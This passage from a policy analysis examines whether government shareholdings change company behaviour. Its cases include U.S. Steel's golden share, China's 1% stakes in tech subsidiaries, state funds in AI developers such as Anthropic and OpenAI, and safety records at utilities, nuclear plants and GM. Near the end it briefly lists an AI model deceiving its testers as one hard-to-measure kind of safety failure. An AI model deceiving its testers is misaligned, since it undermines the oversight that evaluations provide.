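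- move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh or its legal home out of the United States
- change its name
- reduce or delay the investments that Nippon promised
- move production or jobs abroad
- close or idle plants before agreed dates, except for normal temporary stoppages.

The summary also mentioned protections covering pay, foreign raw materials and acquisitions.

The government used its golden share in U.S. Steel within three months of getting it. In early September 2025 the company told about 800 workers at Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel slabs there in November. It planned to keep paying them and to maintain the plant, which would have let it argue that it was not closing the plant. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Lutnick then told the chief executive, David Burritt, that the government would use the golden share to block the plan. On 19 September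 the company said it would keep supplying Granite City with slabs.

U.S. Steel's reversal is the clearest case of a company changing a decision because of a right the government held in it. U.S. Steel announced a plan, an official objected, and the company dropped the plan within weeks. Nippon pays to run a plant that Lincicome calls antiquated. That fits Shleifer and Vishny's prediction that politicians will ask for more when they control a company and private investors own the profits.

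However, the government got its veto by threatening to block a takeover, and it could have used the same threat to demand these promises in an ordinary contract. The golden share made the promises easier to enforce, because an official could stop the plan with a phone call instead of suing for breach of contract, which might have taken years.

Later events at Granite City are harder to attribute to the government's shareholding. In December 2025 U.S. Steel said it would restart a blast furnace there, citing customer demand. By then the United States had a 50% tariff on most imported steel, which made old American furnaces more profitable to run.

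### MP Materials

MP Materials runs a rare-earth mine at Mountain Pass, California. In July 2025 the Defense Department bought $400 million of its preferred stock, convertible into ordinary shares, and received a ten-year warrant. Together these gave the government a stake of about 15%, making it the largest shareholder. The company agreed to build a second, much larger magnet factory.

The same package set a ten-year price floor of $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium, the metals in the strongest magnets, when the market price was well below that. The government also guaranteed that MP would have buyers for everything the new factory made in its first ten years.

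The price floor could easily cost the government more than its shares did. If the market price is $60 a kilogram and MP produces 5,000 tonnes a year, the government would pay MP $50 a kilogram, or $250 million a year. Within two years, it would have spent more than it paid for the stock. Its 15% stake would let it recover at most $37.5 million of each year's payment through the value of its shares.

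The price floor also protects MP against the main danger to its business, a collapse in prices. The Council on Foreign Relations explains that China dominates the industry and can undercut foreign producers before they reach full scale, then restrict supply once they are gone. The $400 million share purchase gave MP cash but not this protection. MP would very probably have built the factory with the floor, the guaranteed sales and an ordinary loan, but it is much less likely to have built it with the share purchase alone.

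The shares mainly affect who gains if the project succeeds. On the Council podcast, Jonathan Hillman, who maintains its tracker, argued that taxpayers who bear the risk of failure should also get some of the profit from success. He cited Chrysler's rescue in 1980, when the government received warrants and made money on them. This is a reasonable argument for taking shares, but it applies even if the company behaves no differently.

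The Pentagon invested $1 billion in the rocket-motor unit of L3Harris, a rocket-engine maker, and three months later the unit won two contracts that L3Harris described as its largest to date. It is harder to tell whether this was favouritism, as Lincicome presents it, because the Pentagon invested to get more missiles, and the same need would have led it to award contracts to a company with no government money in it.

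### Renault and the argument from history

A shareholder vote did not decide any of the American cases. R Street, a free-market think tank, gives a French example of a vote that did. The French state had owned 15% of the carmaker Renault for years. The Florange law of 2014 gave long-term shareholders double votes unless a company's shareholders opted out by a two-thirds majority. Renault's board proposed to opt out and keep one vote for each share.

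To block the proposal, the state needed more than a third of the votes cast. If the holders of 60% of the shares vote, an owner of 15% has a quarter of the votes cast and an owner of 20% has a third. In April 2015 the economy minister, Emmanuel Macron, spent about $1.3 billion to raise the state's stake to almost 20%. The proposal failed because it won only about 60% of the vote, less than the two-thirds it needed.

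The shares themselves were decisive here, because the state needed votes and bought more shares to get them. It used those votes to protect its own voting power rather than to change what Renault built or whom it employed. After months of argument with Nissan, Renault's Japanese partner, the state agreed to limit its votes on most matters, and in 2017 it sold the extra shares. In 2016 it also joined a majority of shareholders in voting against the chief executive's pay, but the vote was only advisory and Renault's board paid him anyway.

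R Street draws the much broader conclusion that even a minority stake is a powerful means of control "regardless of the equity percentage" when a government combines it with political influence over business decisions. This argument is almost circular, because a government with political influence over a company's decisions has some control over the company by definition, whether or not it owns shares.

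Intel cut thousands of jobs while the government was its largest shareholder, even though the cuts were unpopular and the company depended on the government's goodwill. This fits poorly with R Street's argument but does not refute it, because there is no sign that the administration tried to save the jobs. The administration wanted more chips made in America, and may well have thought that a smaller Intel would be better at making them. The cuts do show that owning a stake does not lead a government to intervene in everything.

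R Street's other examples are weaker than its Renault example. It blames Germany's slow broadband on the state's stake in Deutsche Telekom, which lobbied to protect its copper network instead of replacing it, and contrasts this with faster progress in Scandinavia. But the Swedish state was the largest shareholder in Telia and the Norwegian state owned most of Telenor, the leading operators in those countries. State ownership can therefore hardly explain why Germany fell behind, though stronger competition in Sweden and Norway might.

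Governments did interfere at Airbus. After the A380 airliner fell more than two years behind schedule in 2006, the French president and the German chancellor bargained over which country's workers would lose their jobs. The company's chief executive called this "a poison". But when the crisis began, the German government owned no shares directly in Airbus's parent company, and the carmaker DaimlerChrysler held the main German stake. The German government had influence because Airbus had factories in Germany and relied on government loans and orders.

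R Street also chose its cases after the results were known, so they can show that a government with a minority stake sometimes interferes, but not how often. A fairer test would take a complete set of minority stakes and count how often the government intervened. It could use the bank rescue of 2008 and 2009, when the Treasury invested in hundreds of American banks, many of them small.

### Shares, subsidies and pressure

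The American deals rarely show the effect of government shareholding alone. In July 2026 the Commerce Department planned to require seven technology companies to hand over shares in return for federal funding (Nitzberg 2026, *Commerce Dept to demand equity from 7 tech companies as a condition*). If those companies expand, the funding will be a more obvious explanation than the government's shareholding. Most of the companies on Cato's list had also worked with a federal agency or national laboratory under contracts, grants or loans before the government asked any of them for shares.

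Like Intel, TSMC and Micron, an American maker of memory chips, won billions of dollars under the CHIPS Act, but the government took no shares in either. In 2025, while Trump was threatening tariffs on chips, both announced much larger investments in the United States, which was what the administration most wanted from Intel. The government owned no shares in Nvidia either, but CBS News reported that the White House was instrumental in returning the company's chief executive to his job in late 2026.

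On this evidence, subsidies and guaranteed prices explain most of the new investment, and tariffs probably explain more of Apple's interest in Intel than the government's stake does. U.S. Steel's Granite City reversal depended on the government's veto, which gave it no share of profits. The Intel stake seems to have given the government regular access to Intel's managers and a warning before a share sale. It also gave the government a financial reason to find customers for Intel. A 5% holding in OpenAI with no veto would probably work more like the Intel stake than the U.S. Steel veto, although OpenAI has no federal grant for the government to withhold.

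## What have state shareholders done at AI and internet companies in other countries?

Stakes of about 1% have given two governments very different powers. A fund linked to China's internet regulator owns 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which created TikTok, and a government official joined that subsidiary's board in 2021. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, owns roughly 1% of Anthropic and has announced no board seat or veto there.

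### China's 1% stakes

Xi Jinping proposed "special management shares" in 2013 to let the state give up most of its ownership of media companies without losing all control. Officials later did the reverse, buying small stakes in companies that had always been private. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state groups that took such shares to demand at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023). In May 2017 the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, ordered online news services to adopt special management shares.

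The best-known purchases followed between 2020 and 2023. Each was for 1% of a Chinese subsidiary, not of the parent company.

| Parent company | Date | State buyer | Reported rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | April 2020 | Internet regulator's fund | One of three directors; veto over some content decisions and financings |
| ByteDance | April 2021 | Company owned by three state entities, including the regulator's fund | One of three directors; a say in strategy, acquisitions, profits and content |
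| Kuaishou | October 2022 | Beijing's municipal broadcaster | A new director; the company denies any veto |
| Alibaba | January 2023 | Internet regulator's fund | A new director with the same name as an official at the regulator |
| Tencent | October 2023 | Internet regulator's fund | Not published |

The state bought into the subsidiaries because they hold the licences and run the services. Foreigners who buy Weibo's shares get part of a Cayman Islands company, which controls its Chinese operating businesses through contracts. Those businesses brought in 85.9% of Weibo's revenue in 2025, according to Weibo's *Form 20-F*, and the state investor still held its 1% stake in one of them.

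The stakes cost very little. Shen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Beijing's broadcaster paid 1.01 million yuan, about $140,000, for its 1% of the Kuaishou subsidiary. Kuaishou as a whole was then worth well over $10 billion. At that price, the broadcaster is very unlikely to have bought the shares for their dividends.

The ByteDance stake came with the most detailed rights. The new director, Wu Shugang, had worked for the internet regulator and monitored online comment. Sayari's *China’s Use of Golden Shares* (2024) reports that the subsidiary's charter gave him a say in business strategy, investment plans, mergers and the division of profits, and a vote on the top three executives and their pay. Asia Fund Managers' *China takes golden shares in Alibaba, Tencent next* adds that he had some control over content on ByteDance's platforms in China.

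An official who is one of three directors needs a veto to block a decision alone. In *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*, Angela Zhang, a legal scholar then at the University of Hong Kong, told Global Finance that the investments in ByteDance and Weibo's parent, Sina, had brought veto rights over important decisions. Kuaishou said that its own state investor had no such right, although the two were cooperating on content, according to Reuters' *China’s Kuaishou says state broadcaster has no veto rights over business*. Kuaishou had a reason to reassure its other investors, but its claim is plausible because the terms seem to differ between companies.

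### Looking for an effect

Nobody has publicly traced a particular company decision to one of these stakes. Sayari, which sells data on company ownership, identifies the directors and their links to the regulator, but doesn't identify any video, product or acquisition that they blocked. A legal brief from GW Law says the arrangement gives the government control, "or at least the option of it". The evidence fits an option of control better than control itself.

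The most important decision linked to a state shareholding concerns TikTok. Sayari cites media reports that the Chinese state bought into ByteDance's subsidiary in response to the first Trump administration's attempt to force a sale of TikTok's American business, and that it wanted control over the app's recommendation algorithm. But China had already put such algorithms on its list of restricted exports in August 2020, eight months before the purchase, so it could have stopped ByteDance from selling the algorithm without owning any shares.

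Alibaba's biggest concession to the government also came before the state bought a stake in its subsidiary. In April 2021 China's competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) and ordered it to stop preventing merchants from selling on rival sites. The internet regulator's fund bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary 21 months later, to tighten control over the video service Youku and the browser UCWeb.

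The regulator that invests in these companies can also punish them. Under China's amended cybersecurity law, officials can fine a platform up to 10 million yuan for failing to remove banned content, and can suspend its business, shut its website or revoke its licence, according to Weibo's annual report. A Weibo editor who takes down a post may be following the state director's wishes or avoiding a penalty, so the removal alone doesn't show whether the state's shareholding influenced the decision.

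Comparing companies with and without state investors would not easily solve this problem, because the state chose platforms with huge audiences, which it would have watched closely anyway, and bought most of the stakes during a wider crackdown on technology companies. Oster and Osawa reported in The Information that the government had been increasing its influence over the management of online media for years before that. The shares may well give officials earlier information and let them object before a video appears. That would change how censorship works, even if officials blocked few videos that they would otherwise have allowed.

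### State money in Chinese model developers

Chinese AI developers have become more dependent on state money as foreign investors have withdrawn. The foreign share of Chinese venture capital deals by value fell from 54.8% in 2018 to roughly 20% in 2023, according to Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Since early 2025 the government has launched national AI funds and committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures. A start-up that wants to refuse state money now has fewer other investors to turn to, which gives officials some influence even when the state's shares carry no special rights.

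When DeepSeek took outside money for the first time, in June 2026, a state-backed AI fund was the only outside investor that invested directly and kept its voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. The others had to buy into a partnership managed by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which gave them no votes and barred them from selling for five years. The round raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including about 20 billion yuan from Liang himself.

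The fund's voting stake was probably small. If the outside investors put in about 30 billion yuan at a valuation of $50 billion, they bought less than 9% of DeepSeek in total, and the fund was only one of them. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang stayed in control. The fund's votes may still matter later, because it is the only outside investor with votes from that round. More state-backed institutions joined a second round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

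Before the state fund invested in June 2026, DeepSeek had already made choices that might be mistaken for the fund's influence. In April it released its V4 model to run on chips from Huawei, the Chinese company that Beijing hopes will replace Nvidia. It also published the model's weights, the numbers that a trained model computes with, so that anyone with enough hardware could run it. Before the funding round, Liang told investors that he would keep building open models and put research ahead of short-term profit.

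State shareholding does not predict which Chinese developers publish their model weights. The state owns 1% of a subsidiary of Alibaba and 1% of a subsidiary of ByteDance, but Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models while ByteDance has kept its strongest Doubao models closed. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, was already known for its open Kimi models when state-owned China Mobile joined its $2 billion funding round in May 2026 (iAfrica, *China's Moonshot AI Raises $2 Billion at $20 Billion Valuation*).

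Regulation probably affects these companies' models more than state shareholding does. Since August 2023, developers have had to register public chatbots with China's internet regulator and test them for banned content, whoever owns the company. State investors may add a different pressure, because officials who lose public money have to explain the loss. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports a debate in China about how to balance risk and innovation when so much of the capital comes from the state.

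### Foreign state funds in American developers

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 launched it in 2024. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Some of its money is private, since its $49 billion fund includes investors from Asia, Europe and North America, as NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund* reports.

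In 2026 MGX joined a $20 billion round at xAI and helped lead rounds of $30 billion at Anthropic and $122 billion at OpenAI. It has not published what percentage of each company it owns. Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* reports that MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic shares after the first day of trading. That gain was worth slightly more than 1% of the company, so MGX must own more than that.

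GIC, one of Singapore's two large state investors, invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic over three rounds, and its stake was worth about $15 billion at the offer price, according to Chong's *‘IPO and beyond’*. That was about 1% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation. Temasek, the other Singaporean investor, joined Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026, according to GIC (2026). Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in both Anthropic and xAI, and Humain, a Saudi state company, has invested in xAI.

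These stakes bring little formal power. If GIC owns ordinary Class A shares, it probably has less than 1% of Anthropic's votes, because the founders hold 50.1% through a special share. GIC's voting power could roughly double if that share disappeared. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, this would happen after a 450-day transition, which begins once the company that holds the share has included fewer than three of the founders for 90 days in a row. Even then, the Long-Term Benefit Trust would choose most of the board. At OpenAI, the nonprofit foundation appoints the directors, so MGX's shares do not let it choose any.

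MGX has obtained more influence over the new company set up to run TikTok in the United States. In September 2025 it was negotiating for a board seat there, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX board meeting and reviews OpenAI and Altera deals* (Khan, 2025). When the venture began in January 2026, MGX held 15% of it and one of its seven board seats.

No one has shown that state shareholders influenced safety or releases at the American developers. The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX touts participation in Anthropic's $65bn Series H funding* (2026) reported that MGX was excited to support the company's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research". GIC credited Anthropic with "setting a new standard for safety". Investors say such things about companies they have just bought into, and neither fund claimed to have asked for more safety research or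 for any model to come out sooner or later. A private request could easily leave no public trace, so the lack of such a claim is only weak evidence that the funds never made one.

Anthropic at first ruled out Gulf investment on national security and moral grounds. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. But in July 2025 he told staff that the company would seek money from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* reports that he acknowledged this would probably enrich "dictators" and called it "a real downside".

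In the same memo, Amodei said he still opposed building large training clusters in the Middle East. He also warned that the prospect of more money in later rounds could give Gulf investors some soft power over the company. Investors can have this kind of influence without votes, because if a developer will need another $10 billion next year, its executives have a reason not to annoy the people likely to provide it.

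Anthropic is now much harder to pressure in this way. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It raised another $81.3 billion when it listed in November. It will need far more to pay for the computing it has ordered, but public investors can now supply much of that. OpenAI is more exposed to this pressure because it expects to lose money and MGX has invested in it repeatedly.

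OpenAI also agreed in May 2025 to build a data centre in Abu Dhabi with G42, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs along with MGX. MGX's shareholding in OpenAI may have contributed to the agreement, but Abu Dhabi also offered land, power and capital, and the project depended on American permission to export the chips. The agreement is therefore poor evidence of a shareholder's influence.

### States that build or back their own developers

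Abu Dhabi's government funds the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre that makes the Falcon models. TII has no outside shareholders, so officials who want a different model or licence don't have to persuade other owners.

TII's licences are the best evidence that state money can change the terms of a release. When it published Falcon 40B in May 2023, TII asked commercial users for a 10% royalty on revenue above $1 million. Within days it dropped the royalty and switched to Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows free commercial use. State backing probably made the decision easier, because a laboratory with a government budget can afford to give up royalties and Abu Dhabi wanted international recognition as an AI centre.

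But TII became more restrictive with its next large model, Falcon 180B, in September 2023. Companies could use it freely in their own products but needed permission to sell access to it as a hosted service. Falcon's terms were not unusual for the time. Meta, a private-sector company, had required businesses with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a licence when it published Llama 2 two months earlier.

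State backing probably had more effect on which languages the Gulf's models handled well. In August 2023 a G42 company, an Abu Dhabi university and the American chipmaker Cerebras released Jais, an Arabic and English model, also under Apache 2.0. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up Humain in May 2025, and the company launched an Arabic chatbot that August, first for users in Saudi Arabia. American models could already write Arabic, but their developers had much less reason to prioritise it.

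G42 made its best-documented concession to the US government, which owned none of its shares but had enough leverage because it controlled exports of the chips G42 needed. To keep access to American technology, G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sold its investments in Chinese companies. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, under a deal backed by assurances to both the American and Emirati governments.

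In France, the public investment bank Bpifrance has held a small stake in Mistral AI since the start-up's first funding round in 2023. Mistral published its first model under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence that September. In February 2024 it kept its new flagship, Mistral Large, closed and sold access through Microsoft. In December 2025 it returned to Apache 2.0 for Mistral Large 3. Bpifrance was a shareholder throughout, so its stake cannot explain these changes. Mistral more likely closed its best models because it needed to earn money from them.

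Public investors may help Mistral more by paying for computing. Gulf News reports that Bpifrance, MGX and Mistral plan a computing campus in France with up to 3 gigawatts of capacity, and that Mistral will get priority access. That access could let Mistral train larger models than it could otherwise afford, but it does not determine whom Mistral sells them to or how it licenses them.

Switzerland offers a clearer example of public money leading to greater openness. In September 2025 two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with up to 70 billion weights, under Apache 2.0. They also published the training code and documented the training data, which the large commercial developers generally keep secret. But Apertus was a research project that did not have to make a profit, and OpenAI would still have to make one if a government bought 5% of it.

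### Comparing the rights

The Chinese state's 1% stake in a ByteDance subsidiary gave it a director and a say over content, while GIC's similar percentage stake in Anthropic gave it at most a small number of votes. Saudi Arabia's fund could replace Humain's management. If the US government received 5% of OpenAI in ordinary shares, its formal rights would be most like GIC's. If it could also appoint a director and review model releases, its rights would be closer to China's.

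However, GIC's restraint is a poor guide to how the US government would behave with the same shares. A 2018 American law allows a government committee to review even a small foreign investment in a company with critical technology if the investor gets a board seat, access to confidential technical information or a say in how the company uses the technology. Foreign state funds therefore have a good reason to stay passive. The US government would not face that review, and like the Chinese state at ByteDance, it would own part of a company that it also regulates.

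## Do state-owned companies have a better safety record?

State ownership has no consistent effect on safety in the industries that researchers have studied. Publicly owned utilities in the United States break environmental rules slightly more often than private ones, while listed companies with state shareholders seem to take environmental problems more seriously than those without. A company's relationship with its regulator often matters more than its ownership.

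### American utilities

A power plant must obey the same pollution law whether a city or a private investor owns it. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, used this to compare public and private owners. They examined 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities.

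The comparison allowed for facility size, past violations, earlier action by regulators, local poverty and income, and differences between states and years. Public owners did worse on all four measures.

| Violation | Increase under public ownership, relative to the average |
|---|---|
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act | 9% |
| High-priority breach of the Clean Air Act | 20% |
| Breach of drinking water limits or treatment rules | 14% |
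| Failure to test water or report the results properly | 29% |

These gaps are small in absolute terms because violations are uncommon. In an average year about 5% of the power plants and hospitals were high-priority violators, so a 20% increase means roughly one more violator for every 100 facilities. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air pollution sample to other industries, publicly owned facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

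Their explanation is partly financial. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while a public one may need politicians to approve higher bills. Fines also work badly against a public owner, because the public ends up paying them, and a regulator can hardly close a town's only water supply. Public owners have political allies too. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court when it tried to build a dam in breach of the Endangered Species Act, but Congress then exempted the dam.

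Regulators were about 20% less likely to fine a public plant or hospital that broke the Clean Air Act than a private one. They were slightly less likely to take formal action against public water utilities, but that difference was not statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro count it as evidence anyway, because their data cover nearly every large utility. This is unconvincing, because chance could still have affected which violators regulators pursued, even if the data covered every case.

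The leniency over fines is more striking because the owner and the regulator were usually different governments. Local authorities owned most of the public facilities, while state and federal agencies enforced the law. If the federal government owned part of an AI developer, a federal agency regulating it would be closer to the company than those agencies were to the local facilities.

Konisky warned against treating the study as a simple case for privatisation, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). He said private ownership could reduce accountability, and public agencies might comply better with stronger incentives and more help.

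### Listed companies with state shareholders

However, the economists Po-Hsuan Hsu, Hao Liang and Pedro Matos found that state-owned companies responded more to environmental issues than other companies did. Their paper, *Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement*, covers listed companies in 44 countries from 2004 to 2017. The effect was larger when the company's home government held more of the shares and when more of its operations were in its home country. State-owned companies also did more on social issues, but their corporate governance was no better.

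The effect was also stronger in countries with weak environmental regulation, which suggests that some governments use their shares as a substitute for law. Another possible explanation is that governments keep shares in the companies that already face the most environmental scrutiny, such as energy producers. A 2017 version of the paper by Hsu, Liang and Matos offers a better test. It found that state-owned companies improved their environmental performance more than others did after governments signed the Copenhagen Accord on climate change in 2009. This makes it more likely that the shareholding itself had an effect. It also suggests that state-owned companies follow their government's current priorities, which in 2009 included the climate.

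In the same version, Hsu and colleagues attribute the effect to shares that governments held directly in domestic companies. They found no such effect from foreign state owners or sovereign wealth funds. If the same holds for AI, a public wealth fund that collected dividends and rarely voted would probably have little effect on safety. The Sanders fund might behave more like a direct government owner, because it is meant to use its votes.

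The American and international results can be reconciled. Environmental engagement covers more than obeying the law, and a company can adopt ambitious targets while still breaching a pollution limit. The owners also differ, and a listed company can raise money from private investors to pay for cleaner equipment, while a city water department cannot. The American study is the better guide to the narrower question of whether a company follows safety rules.

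The level of government that controls a company may matter too. *Government's green grip* found that companies in China controlled by the most central or the most local levels of government had weaker environmental performance than those in between. Liang and Langbein found that sulphur dioxide emissions were lower where state-owned companies were more dominant, but only in Chinese provinces with few corruption investigations. The reason for this difference is unclear, because few investigations could mean either that officials were honest or that nobody was checking.

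### Political connections in China

State-owned companies often employ former officials, so it is easy to confuse the effect of the state's shares with the effect of political connections. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) separates the two, using data on about 280 listed Chinese companies in mining, metals, chemicals, oil and construction. Between 2008 and 2013, 1,332 workers died in accidents at these companies.

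Fisman and Wang called a company connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice mayor of its home city, or had held an equal or higher government post. Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year for every 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at the others. After adjusting for size, industry, province and other differences, they estimated that the death rate at connected companies was two to three times the rate at the others. Individual companies also had higher death rates when they had a connected executive than when they did not.

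On average, the state owned a larger share of the connected companies, but controlling for its shareholding did not change the result. In the economists' models of the number of deaths, the only other consistent predictor was a company's sales, not the percentage of shares the state owned. The study gives no reason to think that state shareholding itself made workplaces safer or more dangerous, though it was not designed to measure that effect.

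Connections seem to have worked by keeping inspectors away. In years without a fatal accident, newspapers reported no major safety violations at connected companies, compared with a rate of 4.6% at similar unconnected ones. There were so few cases that the gap could be due to chance. In years with a fatal accident, the rate was about 16% in both groups, so connections apparently gave no protection once somebody had died.

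Some provinces then stopped promoting officials who missed safety targets, and the death rate fell by 86% at connected companies and by 30% at unconnected ones. This is promising evidence that a regulator with the right incentives can overcome a company's political influence. But provinces chose whether to adopt the policy, and deaths were falling across the country anyway.

Officials who lose promotions over deaths also have a reason to hide them. In a later paper on China's official limits on accidental deaths, Fisman and Wang found a sharp break in reported deaths at the limit, which suggests that officials manipulated the figures. Some of the 86% fall may therefore reflect underreporting rather than safer mines. The link between connections and deaths is more reliable, because it also holds for accidents that killed at least three people, which are harder to conceal.

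### Profit and nuclear safety

One argument for public ownership is that private owners neglect safety to make more money. The American nuclear industry provides a partial test. From the late 1990s, many states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities transferred about half of the country's commercial reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. A utility with regulated prices could often pass the cost of a shutdown on to its customers, but the new owners had to pay it themselves. This compares private companies with weaker and stronger profit incentives, so it does not directly test the effect of state ownership.

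*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved at nuclear reactors after regulated utilities transferred them to new owners, although critics had feared that the new owners would ignore safety. An earlier version of the study, in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (Hausman, 2013), covers 103 reactors and compares changes at those that were transferred with changes at those that stayed with regulated utilities. After a transfer, unplanned shutdowns and power changes fell by 17%, fires by 46% and serious enforcement actions by 35%.

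These estimates are imprecise, and any of the true effects could be zero. However, the transferred reactors also ran for more of the time, giving them more opportunity to have accidents. For a given level of output, unplanned shutdowns and power changes fell by 28% and enforcement actions by 42%. Both results are statistically significant.

The likely reason is that a nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money whenever it stops. A fire in the turbine hall is dangerous and also loses the owner sales, so the same maintenance protects both safety and revenue. Hausman points out that this may not apply to spent fuel storage or site security, where a failure need not interrupt production. She also could not measure the risk of a catastrophic accident. All the reactors had the same federal regulator, which keeps inspectors at plants and can order a reactor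 to shut down.

An AI developer has a similar incentive to prevent failures that would take its own service offline or drive customers away, but a weaker incentive to prevent harm to strangers. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the developer may lose no money unless a court or regulator makes it pay.

### General Motors' ignition switch

In the 2000s General Motors sold millions of small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A knock or a heavy key ring could move it out of the "run" position, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. The federal government owned most of the company for part of the time the defect went uncorrected.

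| Date | Event | Treasury's stake |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | GM approves a switch that falls short of its own specification | None |
| 2005 | GM engineers study reports of stalling, but the company rejects a redesign | None |
| October 2006 | A Cobalt crashes fatally in Wisconsin, and a state trooper later links the switch to the airbags | None |
| November 2007 | The federal safety regulator declines to investigate | None |
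| July 2009 | A new GM emerges from bankruptcy | About 61% |
| 2010 | The regulator reviews the Cobalt again and again declines to investigate | About 61% until November, then about a third |
| December 2013 | The Treasury sells its last shares | None |
| February 2014 | GM begins the recall | None |

In September 2007, the head of the defects assessment division at the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, proposed an investigation after 29 complaints and four fatal crashes. A panel at the agency saw no "discernible trend" and rejected the proposal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Pattern’ of problems seen in GM cars, but regulators declined to act* (2014).

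*New House Report Blasts NHTSA* (2014) reports that GM eventually recalled about 2.2 million of the cars in the United States. By September 2014 the defect had been linked to at least 19 deaths, and GM's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

The Treasury's ownership cannot explain how the delay began. GM had known about the stalling for more than four years, and the regulator had already refused to investigate, before the government owned any shares. The regulator's 2010 decision not to investigate is more suspicious, because the Treasury was about to sell GM shares to the public. It raised about $13.5 billion in that November's offering, so a 5% lower price would have cost it nearly $700 million. But the regulator had made the same decision in 2007, when the government had no shares to sell.

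The regulator's general weakness is a better explanation. Republican staff on a House committee concluded that the agency had enough information to identify the defect by 2007 and failed to follow up the trooper's finding, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US House of Representatives Energy and Commerce Committee review* (2014). They also questioned the agency's technical competence and training. Democrats on the committee replied that GM had known far more than the regulator, according to Fleet Management Weekly's *House Dems Defend NHTSA*. In June 2015, well after the Treasury had sold its shares, the Transportation Department's inspector general still found significant failures in the agency's oversight of car safety, according to Law360 (2015).

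No evidence has emerged that anyone in government knew about the defect and kept it quiet, which would have been necessary for the Treasury's share sale to have caused the delay. The timing does look suspicious, because the recall began only two months after the last sale. But the Treasury had promised not to run GM, and an investigation that GM commissioned found that even senior executives learned of the defect only shortly before the recall. Although GM had an interest in that conclusion, it is consistent with years of confusion among the company's engineers and lawyers.

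Politicians accused the regulator of favouritism over another GM car. In June 2011 a Chevrolet Volt caught fire three weeks after the regulator crash-tested it, but the regulator did not open a formal investigation until November. At a hearing in January 2012, Republicans asked whether it had kept quiet to protect a company the government partly owned. The head of the regulator denied it. The government's shareholding made the delay harder to defend, whether or not the suspicion was fair.

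The rescue had a clearer effect on GM's legal liability. The 2009 bankruptcy, which the government financed, left many claims with the old company. Steinzor (2015) describes how GM used this protection to fight off many of the lawsuits over the ignition switch, though an appeals court later allowed some of them to proceed. Protection from lawsuits weakens a company's reasons to find and fix old defects. A government could grant that protection without owning any shares, but it is more likely to do so for a company it is trying to save.

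### Applying the evidence to AI

The lesson that applies most easily to AI is the importance of an independent regulator. Chinese officials appear to have protected their friends' companies until their own promotions depended on safety, and America's car regulator missed a fatal defect both when the government owned shares in GM and when it did not. If the government bought shares in an AI developer, it would matter who tested the company's models, whether they could stop a release, and whether their careers depended on the officials who managed the shares.

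A 5% government stake would probably have a smaller effect, good or bad, than either study found. Konisky and Teodoro studied facilities that governments owned entirely, and Hsu and colleagues found a larger effect where the government owned more.

An AI company's safety record would also be very hard to measure. Regulators can count deaths in a mine or fires at a reactor, but AI has no agreed equivalent. Deceiving testers, leaking private data and helping a user write malware are different kinds of failure, and outsiders often depend on the developer to report them. A developer that starts looking harder for failures will also appear to have more of them.

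Even with a good definition, there are too few frontier developers for a comparison like Hausman's. Suppose one developer averages ten serious incidents a year, and the incidents occur independently. Chance alone would commonly move the yearly total up or down by about three. If a government stake raised the average by 20%, as public ownership did for high-priority air pollution violations, it would add two incidents a year, too few to detect in a single year's figures.

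## Would a government owner want more caution or more speed?

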